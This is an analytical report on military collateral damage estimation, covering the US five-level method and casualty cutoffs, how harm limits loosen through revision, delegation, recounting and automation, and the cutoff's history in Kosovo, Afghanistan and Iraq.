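# How limits on acceptable harm change in institutions that rely on automated estimates

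## What are casualty estimates and cutoffs, and how can a limit drift?

Before a strike, military planners forecast the harm it will do to civilians and civilian buildings. This forecast is called a collateral damage estimate. The US armed forces follow a written five-level procedure, the estimation methodology, which NATO has also approved for its own operations. The fifth level produces a casualty estimate, the number of civilians the planners expect the strike to kill or injure. For years, US commanders compared this number with the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, or NCV (here, the casualty cutoff), to determine how senior the person approving the strike had to be. Both the cutoff and the method behind the estimate have changed from war to war. The question of whether numerical estimates hold an institution's limit in place or make it easier to loosen also applies outside the armed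 forces, since companies that develop AI systems now set thresholds for the risk they will accept.

### One strike, from request to approval

Suppose a US ground unit in Afghanistan in 2009 asks for an air strike on a compound. The figures in this example are invented, but the procedure comes from *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a US Joint Staff briefing. The request goes to a cell of targeting specialists at the headquarters in Afghanistan, who work with their counterparts at US Central Command and the air operations centre and consult the intelligence agencies if needed. They confirm that the compound is a military target, look for civilian buildings within reach of the bomb's effects, and find a family house. They then try to keep the house out of danger by choosing a smaller weapon, a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is inside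 the compound, or a different point of aim. They estimate casualties only if the house is still too close, using the floor area affected, the usual number of people in such a house and a factor for how many of them the blast would hurt. In this example it is still too close, and they estimate six casualties by night, when the family is at home, and two by day.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the full rules for what happens next, which depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of three, the night figure is over and the day figure is under, so the planners mark the strike "day attack only" and the decision can stay in the theatre of war. With a cutoff of one, both figures are over for the same house, bomb and family, so the strike becomes a "5-High" and the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless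 an order has delegated it. Whoever holds the decision then hears a briefing and approves or refuses the strike, and the staff passes the answer to the units involved.

### What the law asks

The decision also has a legal limit that does not depend on the cutoff. Proportionality, a rule of the law of war, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This wording is from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that the United States has not joined, but writers in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, note that the protocol's main targeting rules reflect customary law. Under a separate duty, an attacker first has to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and proportionality then applies to the harm that remains.

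Because the rule uses the words "expected" and "anticipated", lawyers judge an attack on what the attacker knew, or should have known, when planning, approving and launching it. The actual death toll matters only as evidence of how reasonable the forecast was. A commander has only a forecast to act on, and if legality depended on outcomes, the same decision on the same information would be lawful on a day when the street happened to be empty and unlawful on the next. By the same reasoning, a reckless strike is not excused because it happens to kill nobody. But the rule makes legality depend heavily on the forecast, and so on the person or system that produces it. A staff with a low estimate on file can use it to show what it expected, and a critic then has to show that the staff should have known better.

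No formula converts civilian harm and military advantage into a common unit. The writers in Just Security, who have served in military operations, call the judgement highly subjective because the two are unlike and each is hard to measure. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* explains that the proportionality rule still requires the attacker to assess how much the anticipated advantage is worth.

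### What the cutoff decides

A cutoff uses only one of those two quantities, the casualty estimate, and ignores the value of the target. If the estimate E exceeds the cutoff N, a more senior person must decide whether to strike. A strike under the cutoff can still be unlawful. With a cutoff of ten and an estimate of four, killing four people to destroy one parked motorcycle is surely excessive. The estimate also leaves out property, so a bomb that falls beside a town's only waterworks at three in the morning might have an estimate of zero and still do excessive damage. A strike over the cutoff can also be lawful, for example if fifteen people are at risk and the target is a missile crew about to fire on a city.

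The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the methodology for estimating collateral damage neither limits nor increases a commander's duties under the law of war, and they tell officers not to use it as the sole reason for holding fire on a lawful target. Similarly, in CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), a manual from the French forces' joint doctrine centre, the estimate identifies the level of command that may decide on a strike but does not itself authorise or prohibit one.

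The casualty limit is part of the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how a force may attack. These rules can be stricter than the law. For instance, the law may allow an attack on a mosque that enemy fighters are using, while the rules permit it only in self-defence. For US forces, the President or the Secretary of Defense sets the casualty thresholds for an operation, and a regional commander may issue them if neither has. Two forces in the same war can therefore have different limits. In Afghanistan in 2009, the Joint Staff noted, US aircraft followed US rules and all other aircraft followed other rules, so the approval needed to strike a particular house could depend on whose aircraft flew.

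There may also be several levels of approval. In an example from Just Security, an estimate of two civilian deaths moves the decision on a strike from the targeting team to a one-star general or admiral. Policy sometimes turns a casualty figure into something close to a ban. From 2013, the Obama administration required "near certainty" that counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities would kill or injure no civilians. US doctrine dropped the term "non-combatant casualty cutoff value" (NCV) in 2018, but approval still depends on how many casualties the rules of engagement allow.

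People who study civilian harm disagree about whether a fixed casualty cutoff is useful. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a paper for an international commission on military AI, argues that a fixed benchmark pulls commanders away from the case-by-case reasoning the law demands, until they merely rubber-stamp a calculation. This is a claim about habit, since the legal duty to reason doesn't change. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without a cutoff or something like it there is no "forcing mechanism" to make officials discuss what harm is acceptable. Both could be right, because Holewinski is talking about setting the number before a campaign and Dorsey about applying it in strike after strike.

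### Five ways a limit can loosen

Threshold drift is a change over time in the harm an institution accepts in practice, whether or not its written limit changes. Drift can tighten or loosen the limit in practice. Loosening can take five forms, and someone who watched only the cutoff would notice just one.

A limit can change by order. If an order raises the cutoff from five to ten, strikes with casualty estimates of six to ten no longer go to higher commanders.

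The cutoff can also stay the same while lower-ranking officers gain the power to approve strikes above it. The 2015 instruction allows this, because it sends a "5-High" strike to Washington unless someone has delegated the authority to approve it. Suppose a general delegates approval of strikes above the cutoff to a colonel. The estimate and the cutoff are the same, but the person weighing the deaths is closer to the fight, probably has less time, and answers for a smaller part of the war. The colonel may well refuse as often as the general did, but the cutoff was useful because it brought in the judgement of someone further from the fight, and delegation removes some of that distance.

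A lower estimate can have the same effect as a higher cutoff, but less visibly. If planners estimate eight casualties where they would once have estimated twelve, a strike falls below a cutoff of ten even though nobody has changed the cutoff. The estimate can change because the inputs change, such as the assumed number of people in a house at noon, or because the counting rules change. In the 2015 edition of their instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff added a procedure for counting only the affected percentage of a large building that has both military and civilian uses. Forty civilians spread evenly through such a building count as forty if planners include the whole building, but as ten if they include only the quarter that the weapon's effects reach. The instruction also excludes people whom planners judge to be voluntary human shields, so a judgement about motive can lower the total.

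French doctrine shows that the tolerance for harm can be built into the estimation method. For the first four levels of the procedure, the defence staff sets how much risk a strike may pose to civilians. CICDE gives 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent as examples of values that may differ between theatres. Raising the limit from 1 to 10 per cent shortens the distance at which planners must treat a house as endangered. Some strikes would then clear an early level without anyone producing a casualty estimate.

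None of this proves that standards have become lax. A revised method may be more accurate, and the estimate of ten for the large building may be closer to the truth than the estimate of forty. A recalibration could spare commanders false alarms or correct a tendency to underestimate, as one assessment reported in Defense Daily observes. Distinguishing a better estimate from a more convenient one requires validation, which means checking the forecasts against the harm that followed.

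A limit can also drift when it is applied to more types of target. According to the Joint Staff, strike approval depends on the type of target as well as on the estimate. A force may reserve a high cutoff for a few senior enemy commanders. If it extends that cutoff to ordinary fighters, the number in the orders stays the same but applies to strikes on far more people. Dorsey quotes an operator who told the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that, in Gaza, anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed in a strike that would kill 20 civilians, "even without special permission". Proportionality should restrict these strikes most, because killing a junior fighter brings little military advantage, but the cutoff allows as many civilian deaths as it does for a senior commander.

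The last form is volume. A cutoff applies to each strike, so the harm it lets through in a day is at most the cutoff multiplied by the number of strikes. Treat the number as deaths, for simplicity, although the US estimate counts the injured too. With a cutoff of 20:

| Cutoff | Strikes per day | Most expected deaths per day without higher approval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 |
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 |
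| 10 | 250 | 2,500 |

These figures are ceilings for strikes within the cutoff. Most strikes would fall well below it, and any approved above it at a higher level would add to the total. In the third row, a force that halves its cutoff while going from 5 strikes a day to 250 can truthfully announce a stricter rule, even though its ceiling is 25 times what it was. The proportionality rule does not limit this increase, because it applies to each attack separately, comparing that attack's harm with its advantage. Only a cumulative limit, a cap on total expected harm over a day or a campaign, would do so.

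### Revision by order and change that nobody decides

Some limits are loosened by order, when a commander signs a new cutoff or the Joint Chiefs of Staff reissue the estimation methodology. Their *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) replaced a manual from 2007, and new editions followed in 2012 and 2015. Such a change has a date, an author and sometimes a stated reason. The reason may be a good one, because accepting more harm per target can be justified in a war where each target matters more. People inside the institution can see the change, but outsiders may not be able to. According to Defense Daily, the edition after 2015 is classified, so outsiders cannot compare its counting rules with the old ones.

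A limit can also loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it. For example, when the buildings around a target differ in strength, an analyst may base the estimate on the weakest, which tends to give a higher casualty figure, or on a stronger one, which may give a lower figure. In the 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask analysts to choose whatever best reflects the situation, to be consistent and to record the assumption. Over a few months, a busy cell could still shift from the cautious choice to the other without anyone ordering it, and each estimate would be defensible. Greater use of field estimates, the quick spoken kind that aircrew or forward observers make when time is short, could also loosen a limit. The instruction treats them as a degraded method with more risk. If they grow from a tenth of all strikes to half, the institution is accepting more risk under unchanged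 rules.

In this report, threshold drift covers both formal revisions to a limit and gradual changes that go unnoticed. The two tend to mix in real campaigns. A commander may formally approve what units were already doing, and an order that delegates approval can change the volume of strikes in ways its author never considered.

### Three degrees of automation

The Joint Chiefs of Staff designed the casualty estimation methodology so that analysts could apply it with or without an automated tool. In the simplest case, an analyst measures distances on an image, looks up hazard distances and population densities in printed tables, and fills in a worksheet. This process already standardises the analyst's judgement, but a colleague can follow every step, and the work goes only as fast as a person can complete the form.

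Software applies the same formula and tables as a manual estimate, but faster and with less work. The training course that the Joint Staff described in 2009 lasted 40 hours, including four on a program called the JADOCS CDE Wizard. Software also makes changes harder to notice, though probably only a little. A change to a stored table alters every later estimate, and the officer who receives the total may not see which entry changed.

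AI that also proposes targets is a larger step. Dorsey discusses systems that generate lists of people or places to attack, including Lavender and the Gospel, which Israeli forces have reportedly used in Gaza. Dorsey expects such tools to automate harm estimates as well, using past strikes and statistical patterns instead of the published formula that older software applied. A force could still let a machine nominate targets while analysts worked out each estimate by hand. Software that estimates harm speeds up the checking of targets that people have already found, whereas a machine that finds targets can multiply the strikes to which a cutoff applies, up to the limits set by the supply of aircraft, bombs and approving officers.

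## How is a casualty estimate calculated, and how accurate is it?

US planners apply several tolerances for harm before they estimate casualties at the fifth level of their method. In the 2015 edition of their instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff build these tolerances, which are independent of the cutoff, into the distances that planners measure.

### The five levels

At each of the first four levels, planners measure a set distance outwards from the target, or from the point where the bomb should land. This distance is officially called the collateral effects radius, or hazard radius for short. If they find no homes, schools or other civilian objects within this radius, the result is "low" and the analysis stops. If they find any, the result is "high" and they move up a level. A low result holds only for the kind of weapon, and the way of using it, that the planners assumed.

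| Level | What the planners have settled | What they tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet: one radius covers almost every conventional weapon | Under 10% chance of a serious wound to a person standing in the open |
| 2 | A guided weapon of some kind | The same |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuse setting | The same |
| 4 | Also the types of building nearby | Under 1% structural damage to those buildings |
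| 5 | All of this, and the number of people at risk | Casualties up to the cutoff |

The radius generally shrinks from level to level because the planners give up options at each one. The Joint Chiefs present this as a balance between the risk to civilians, the risk to the mission and the risk to the attacking force, since each new restriction protects people near the target but leaves the aircrew less freedom. If soldiers and civilians share the target building, or the enemy is holding human shields there, the planners must go to level 5 even if an earlier level gives a low result, and however small the weapon. Level 5 is also the only level at which the final result can be "high".

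### Who counts as zero

People outside the radius can still be harmed. For the first three levels, weapons specialists set the radius at the distance where a person standing unprotected on open rolling ground, in a summer-weight uniform, has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At level 4 they base the radius on buildings instead of people. Because planners cannot predict who will be walking past, they assume at this level that civilians are indoors. They also assume that falling walls and debris would cause most of the deaths and injuries.

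Planners count no casualties beyond the radius. Suppose fifty people are shopping at a market just past a level 3 radius, and each has a 9 per cent risk of a serious wound. On average, 4.5 of them would be seriously wounded, but the planners would still record a low result and make no casualty estimate. If the cutoff for sending a strike to a higher commander were three casualties, a strike with an estimate of four in a nearby house would go to that commander, and the strike beside the market would not.

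These figures are invented, and they probably overstate the danger. The specialists add an allowance to each radius, large enough to cover about 90 per cent of bombs that land off target. For guided weapons they assume the least accurate guidance system, and they round the result up. A shopper at the edge would run the full 9 per cent risk only if the bomb missed towards the market by most of that allowance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the method conservative, which seems fair for the bomb's own effects in ordinary conditions. But two of their caveats suggest that it can also understate the danger. The tables assume rolling terrain and soft soil, and on flat open ground the true radius can be significantly larger. Also, no one had yet characterised the debris that a blast throws out of a building, although troops had seen it endanger civilians.

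### The formula

If civilian buildings remain inside the radius after level 4, planners count people. For each building or open space, they work out:

Casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The affected floor area is the building's length times its width times its number of floors, multiplied by the fraction of the building within the radius. The analyst judges that fraction to the nearest 5 per cent. Planners then total the results for all the buildings, add the number of any human shields and any casualties that specialist agencies forecast from chemical releases or floods, and round up to a whole number. They do this separately for day, night and special events such as religious holidays.

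The number of people per 1,000 square feet comes from a regional table with entries for about two dozen kinds of place, such as a poor family's house, a museum or a zoo. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces these tables for the regional commands.

The casualty factor is either 1.0, meaning planners count everyone in the affected area as a casualty, or 0.25, meaning they count one person in four. They use 1.0 for people outdoors and for civilians inside a target that soldiers and civilians share. For neighbouring buildings, they divide the radius in half and use 1.0 if the building reaches into the inner half, or 0.25 if only the outer half touches it.

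In another invented example, a neighbouring building has 4,000 square feet of floor, half of it within the radius, and the table lists 6 people per 1,000 square feet. The affected 2,000 square feet should hold 12 people. The estimate is 12 at a factor of 1.0 and 3 at a factor of 0.25. With a cutoff of 5, the first result is "5 High" and goes up the chain of command, while the second is "5 Low" and stays with the local commander.

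Nearly identical strikes could produce these two results. If the building's nearest corner is one step inside the midline of the radius, the estimate is 12. If it is one step outside, the estimate is 3. The estimate changes fourfold, though the danger to the people in the building hardly changes. The specialists presumably chose two values to keep the sum simple enough to do by hand, which causes the jump at the midline.

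The estimate is just as sensitive to the number of people. For the same building and a cutoff of 5:

| People per 1,000 square feet | Estimate at factor 1.0 | Estimate at factor 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 (low) | 1 (low) |
| 6 | 12 (high) | 3 (low) |
| 10 | 20 (high) | 5 (low) |
| 12 | 24 (high) | 6 (high) |

At densities above 2.5 and up to 10 occupants per 1,000 square feet, the casualty factor alone determines who must approve the strike. At the lower factor, doubling the density from 6 to 12 pushes the estimate over the cutoff. Occupancy could plausibly double in a war, when families take in relatives who have fled. The tables reflect what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "socialized cultural norms", meaning how people in a region normally use a house, a school or a market. Commanders may replace a table entry with a better figure from troops on the ground or from watching the site, but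 that figure holds only while the watching continues. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly inferred how many people remained in buildings from mobile-phone activity in the area.

The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that no precise means exists to predict who will be present, and write that nobody should ever portray a level 5 result as a precise "casualty count". They also require analysts to tell the commander about assumptions and uncertainties. But the result is one number for day, one for night and one for any special event, with no range around any of them. In the example, if the true density could be anything from 3 to 12 people per 1,000 square feet, the lower factor gives an estimate between 2 and 6. An officer who sees "3" against a cutoff of 5 cannot tell from the number that the estimate might be above 5.

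### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate leaves out some possible harm. Planners do not count people walking or driving past unless they can predict a crowd, as with rush-hour traffic or a parade. They also assume that the weapon works as designed and that the crew delivers it as planned, so the estimate excludes harm caused by a failed guidance system. For tank guns, and for aircraft guns and rockets up to 105 millimetres, the instruction requires no collateral damage estimate, although legal requirements still apply.

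A larger source of error precedes the calculation. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, operational feedback indicated that most collateral damage incidents resulted from misidentified targets, which the formula cannot correct. If planners mistake a family's home for a barracks, they treat the people inside as the target and count only the neighbours. They could then do the calculation correctly and still estimate zero civilian casualties.

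The Joint Chiefs also leave out secondary explosions, which happen when a bomb sets off fuel or ammunition at the target. They say nobody can consistently measure or predict the damage. They ask commanders to "remain cognizant of any additional risk", which leaves the matter to judgement.

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s attacked a workshop in Hawija, northern Iraq, where Islamic State was making car bombs. The explosives inside went off and destroyed a large part of the surrounding district. The Dutch defence ministry estimated that about 70 people died, including fighters. Researchers working with PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, later estimated that at least 85 civilians died. In 2019 the ministry told parliament that planners had expected no civilians close to the target and, based on earlier strikes on similar workshops, a much smaller secondary explosion.

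A Dutch commission of inquiry into the strike, led by the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager, found in January 2025 that the Dutch had relied heavily on American intelligence and could have known that civilians were living around the workshop. The finding is serious, but better information would not have been enough to correct the estimate, because planners draw the hazard radius from the bomb that the aircraft carries and do not account for explosives on the workshop floor. A family living beyond that radius would still have counted as zero, even if the planners had known they were there.

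Nobody could have predicted the size of the explosion precisely, but leaving it out of the estimate has the same effect as setting it to zero, which is about the least likely value for a bomb factory. The instruction already contains a better method for this kind of problem. When a strike threatens to release a chemical cloud and planners cannot prevent it, a specialist agency models the cloud and the planners add the agency's casualty forecast to their own. They could include a rough upper figure for the explosives in a known bomb factory in the same way.

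The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not list secondary explosions among the method's exclusions in 2009 but did in December 2015, six months after Hawija. The addition may not have been a response to Hawija, since it may date from the 2012 edition, and the 2015 edition's summary of changes does not mention it.

### Did the method change in ways that lower the estimate?

A comparison of the 2009 and 2015 editions shows two changes to the counting rules that could lower an estimate under an unchanged cutoff.

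The clearest case is the 2015 rule that, when soldiers and civilians share a building, planners count only the affected part. Suppose the building in the worked example is itself the target, with an army office on one floor and civilian clerks on the others. In 2009, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told planners to count everyone expected in the building, however little of it the weapon would reach, unless intelligence officers had produced their own estimate of the occupants. Counting everyone gives 4 × 6 = 24 casualties. Under the 2015 rule, planners count only the half of the building within the radius, which gives 12. With a cutoff of 20, the strike would have needed higher approval under the 2009 rule but not under the 2015 rule.

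This revision can only lower an estimate or leave it unchanged, though the lower figure may well be more accurate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told planners to measure the affected part with the wider radius for flying fragments, because people inside the target may have nothing between them and the bomb. In the same edition, planners could also stop treating everyone in such a building as a civilian if "available intelligence" gave a more specific picture, an exception that the matching passage of 2009 did not include. The effect of this exception on the estimate depends entirely on how good the intelligence is.

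Human shields are the second case. In 2009 planners counted every known involuntary shield within the level 1 radius, the widest of all. From 2015 they counted only "unmitigated" shields, so they could leave out people whom a smaller weapon or a different point of aim would protect. If the enemy holds thirty captives in one wing of a compound and the planners aim at the other, the old rule adds thirty to the estimate and the new one may add none. The new rule is arguably more accurate, but it replaces a head count with a judgement about what the weapon will do to people whom the enemy has deliberately put there.

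Not every change went in this direction. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs listed "unwitting" shields, people the enemy had tricked into being present, as a protected group that planners must count. Other changes affected what a commander is told but not the estimate. The 2009 rules required planners to model an accidental hit on a chemical plant near the target, even if they had designed the strike to keep the weapon's effects away from the plant. By 2015 the model was optional, and planners had to provide only a warning box on the commander's graphic.

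No published comparison shows whether these changes lowered estimates in practice. The armed forces could easily produce one by running the files of a few hundred old strikes through both sets of rules. A drop of a tenth in the average estimate would be a small effect, but if the new rules halved estimates for targets in cities, a commander with the same cutoff was in effect working under a looser limit from the day the new edition arrived, in the middle of the campaign against Islamic State.

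The hazard radii change more often than the rules do. In 2009 the specialists were to issue new tables at least twice a year, and by 2015 once a year, on a password-protected site on a classified network. If a new test shortens a radius by a few metres, some houses drop out of the calculation even though the text of the instruction has not changed.

### The software

The Joint Chiefs of Staff authorised two programs for the calculation in 2009, JADOCS and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage. Analysts learned to use the JADOCS "wizard" in training. US forces now use a later program, DCiDE (Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation).

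DCiDE is now part of a larger program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine (DIEE), according to *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a chapter in the fiscal year 2025 report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. A planner can use DIEE to find the target's exact coordinates, work out which weapon would have the desired effect, estimate the collateral damage, and produce the graphic that goes to the person who approves the strike. The group that maintains these tools released two new versions in fiscal 2025 and is developing a cloud-based one. It is also connecting DIEE to the databases and workflow programs that other targeting staff use, with the stated aim of "targeting at scale".

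These tools are in operational use. DOT&E counts more than 18,000 user accounts across the group's products and reports that the tools and data supported more than 500 packages of strikes in fiscal 2025. The most visible operations, against the Houthis in Yemen and Iran in June 2025, involved about 3,600 weapons. Fourteen partner countries also received tools or data, including tables of hazard radii.

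The 2025 updates also aligned DCiDE with edition 3160.01E of the instruction. The 2015 edition is 3160.01B, so the letters imply at least three revisions since then. The formula, tolerances and counting rules described here may all have changed.

Joining these steps in one program probably reduces copying errors, since nobody has to retype coordinates or distances from one system into another. It probably also means that fewer people look at the inputs. New counting rules now reach every analyst with the next update, including those who never read the new edition. Analysts may not notice the change, but every version of a program has a number and a date, which would help anyone find out exactly when the estimates changed.

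### Has anyone checked the forecasts?

A casualty estimate combines a forecast of what the weapon will do with a forecast of how many people will be there. The Pentagon puts a good deal of effort into checking the forecast of weapon effects. DOT&E describes a programme lasting several years in which engineers set off munitions underground and beneath buildings, including a two-storey one, and measure the debris, craters and blast pressure. The results feed into DCiDE. The tests address debris from buildings, a gap that the Joint Chiefs acknowledged in both 2009 and 2015. Specialists have been working to close that gap, but slowly.

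The same group is collecting data from real strikes to verify its tools. Its database includes mission reports, weapon data, graphics and video from US commands responsible for the Middle East and Africa, and the developers want to add details from operational chat logs. These records could show whether a building collapsed as the software predicted, but they are much less likely to show who was inside. The database's listed contents do not include counts of civilian casualties.

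The dispute is over the forecast of people. Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the US government and at the research organisation CNA, says that US forces do not check their casualty forecasts against what happened. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later investigated strikes for human rights groups, says the same. The Pentagon has replied that such statistics are impractical.

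The Pentagon's answer has some force. After most strikes, investigators cannot reach the site. Aerial video does not show bodies under rubble, and in a heavily bombarded city it can be hard to say which bomb killed whom. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff already require analysts to record their assumptions in an electronic folder for each target, and they have a term, collateral damage assessment, for the judgement of actual harm after a strike. The forecasts still need to be compared with the actual harm, though not for every strike. Once the fighting had moved on, investigators could visit a random sample of a hundred sites, compare the dead and injured with the estimates, and learn whether the estimates ran high or low on average.

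The published figures that look most like an error rate are very low. Gregory McNeal, an American law professor who has written in detail about the US procedure, has cited claims that fewer than 1 per cent of pre-planned strikes that followed it caused collateral damage. If that is right, the procedure does well at its main purpose, finding a way to strike without hurting anyone. But the figure is not an error rate for the casualty estimate. It leaves out the riskier field estimates because it covers only planned strikes, and it depends on somebody noticing and reporting the harm.

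Another problem with any figure of this kind is that it counts strikes, not people. If a thousand strikes each have an estimate of zero, and 999 hurt nobody but one kills 70 people, like the strike on Hawija, the procedure has failed in 0.1 per cent of cases. It has also forecast no deaths where there were 70. A government could truthfully quote only the first result, but the second matters more for a question about limits on harm.

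The harm a cutoff permits depends on how accurate the estimates are. If planners' estimates are half the true number on average, a cutoff of 5 allows strikes that can be expected to kill or injure 10 people. If the estimates are twice the true number, the same cutoff stops strikes that would kill or injure 3. A commander who sets a cutoff does not know how much harm it permits unless someone has compared forecasts with outcomes.

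## Where did the numerical cutoff come from?

In 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, the United States was already using a number to decide who could approve a strike. But a retired officer who helped run the first armed drones traces the cutoff to a missed chance to kill the Taliban's leader in 2001. The two accounts suggest different purposes. In Kosovo, a high estimate meant that someone more senior had to approve the strike, whereas the officer remembers commanders wanting a number so that other people would stop interfering.

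### A threshold of 20 in Kosovo

Sewall (2016) recounts in *Chasing Success* that the US military chose its own targets in the Gulf War of 1991 without detailed political guidance until its aircraft bombed a bunker in Baghdad and killed more than 200 civilians. Commanders then stopped bombing the city for five days and struck only five more targets there in the last two weeks of the air campaign. Such a ban stops useful strikes along with harmful ones. Sewall, a former Pentagon official who wrote the book for the Air Force's research institute, argues that the Air Force learned to limit civilian deaths largely to avoid these restrictions.

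In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to make its government stop the violence against Kosovo's Albanians. The allies had expected about two days of strikes and approved only about 50 targets beforehand. Michael Short, the general who ran the air war, resented how they approved the rest. He recalls in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander* that political leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin approved individual fixed targets, while he could attack tanks and other moving targets whenever he thought it appropriate.

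Defense Secretary William Cohen described a lighter process. In a statement quoted by Human Rights Watch, he said that NATO's commanders soon received authority over entire classes of targets, and that governments reviewed only certain sets, including those where strikes were likely to cause many civilian casualties. *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, is closer to Short's version. According to the report, even at the end of the war commanders could approve fixed targets themselves only if the targets were military and the estimated collateral damage was low. But in all three accounts, strikes with a high expected toll went to the politicians.

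Sewall, citing GAO, reports that a US strike needed approval at the highest levels of the US government if planners predicted 20 or more civilian deaths. Elsewhere in the book, Sewall says that it needed the president's own approval. The predictions came from a new program, the Collateral Damage Estimate Tool. It grew out of the Air Force's efforts to predict bomb damage better after US bombs in 1991 damaged Iraq's electricity system more extensively and permanently than planners expected. Engineers who could model damage to a power station could also model harm to the people nearby.

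The estimates, which had been used to send some strikes to the White House, soon also helped to win approval for others. A low predicted toll helped to overcome the allies' legal and political objections, and planners could change the details of a strike to lower the figure. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Sewall that modelling lets commanders lift restraints because they can show their political masters what a particular weapon will do.

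Some of the people involved thought that the number had too much influence. In *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*, Montgomery describes serving as the lawyer in the group that reviewed all the fixed targets. In a passage that Sewall quotes, Montgomery suggests that the estimate became central partly because people wanted "some objective 'number'", however unscientific, instead of a subjective judgement of value. Dorsey later raised a similar worry about fixed benchmarks.

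The threshold could not prevent the worst incidents because nobody had forecast them. About two-thirds of the roughly 500 civilians killed in the campaign died in 12 incidents. In one of these, near Djakovica, NATO aircraft killed more than 70 refugees in a convoy that the pilot had apparently mistaken for a military one. Short could attack moving military vehicles without asking any government. NATO also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because analysts had identified the wrong building. A week later, the campaign's deadliest strike killed 87 people locked in a building.

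### The night Mullah Omar drove away

On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed CIA drone found Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, who led the operations cell for these drones, described the scene to Defense Daily about two decades later. Omar walked out of his house towards his car with four people around him. Lieutenant General Charles Wald, who commanded the air forces, tried to order a strike, but a lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida objected that the four were civilians. Gersten replied that they were bodyguards and that his team had been watching Omar for three days. He was told he could not prove it. Omar drove off, and the team lost him. Afghan officials later said he had died of tuberculosis in 2013.

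According to Gersten, Central Command held a conference several months after the episode to agree on a "predetermined set of numbers" for commanders to use against "the lawyers and other second guessers". The head of Central Command would ask the president beforehand how many civilian deaths he would tolerate. With a cutoff of six, Wald could have said that there were four people near Omar and gone ahead.

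With a cutoff of six, Wald could have ordered the strike even if he had assumed that all four people were civilians, so their identity would have mattered less. The law might well have allowed this, because four civilian deaths are probably not excessive when the target is the enemy's leader and the war has just begun. But Gersten says the lawyer objected that nobody knew who the four people were, and the law also requires an attacker to take feasible precautions, which include finding out. A commander whose cutoff already allows four civilian deaths has less reason to do so. Gersten dislikes the cutoff for a different reason. He thinks it cannot allow for the confusion and speed of war, and that commanders should make the judgement themselves.

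All of this is one participant's recollection. Defense Daily also interviewed Deptula, who directed the air operations centre for the Afghan war, but it quotes nothing from him about the episode and doesn't say whether Gersten attended the conference. Gersten says that nobody discussed a casualty limit as such before September 2001, but that cannot be true of the whole military, given the threshold in Kosovo.

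Gersten's account may be true of the part he knew. The Kosovo threshold applied to fixed targets, which staffs could study in advance, whereas Omar was getting into a car. If Gersten remembers the conference correctly, it probably contributed a number for targets that left no time to consult anyone. In April 2003, Major General Stanley McChrystal, then on the Joint Staff, told reporters that strikes on fleeting targets had a faster legal review but "all fit into pre-thought out criteria". *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's 2003 report on the invasion of Iraq, quotes him. McChrystal's remark supports the idea of limits set in advance, but not Gersten's account of why Central Command wanted them.

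### The limit of 30 in Iraq

By the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any planned air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, according to the New York Times article *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (Gordon, 2003). The information came from Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who had commanded the air war and had just presented its lessons to American and allied officers.

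Other accounts vary. Sewall writes that strikes at this level needed the president's approval, citing a Washington Post article, but Human Rights Watch cites the same article for the claim that the decision was Rumsfeld's. Gordon also names Rumsfeld, so Sewall's version is probably a mistake. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009), an opinion piece, reproduces a written question that gives the limit as 50 and asks whether the policy still applies in Afghanistan. The word "deleted" appears in place of an answer.

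It is also unclear what the 30 counted. Gordon refers to deaths and Human Rights Watch to casualties, which in the US method include the injured. A strike expected to kill 20 people and wound 40 would have been under the limit by Gordon's wording and far over it by Human Rights Watch's.

Gordon also reported that commanders proposed more than 50 strikes above the limit and that all of them were approved. This figure comes from one well-placed source, Moseley, and is hard to reconcile with what a senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch. The official said that officers briefed a list of 24 to 28 targets with high collateral damage estimates up to President Bush, and that US forces struck 20 of them. The figures may not be comparable, since one target can need several strikes and commanders may have made further requests once the war began. Neither source says whether anyone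 refused the remaining four to eight targets or whether the war ended first.

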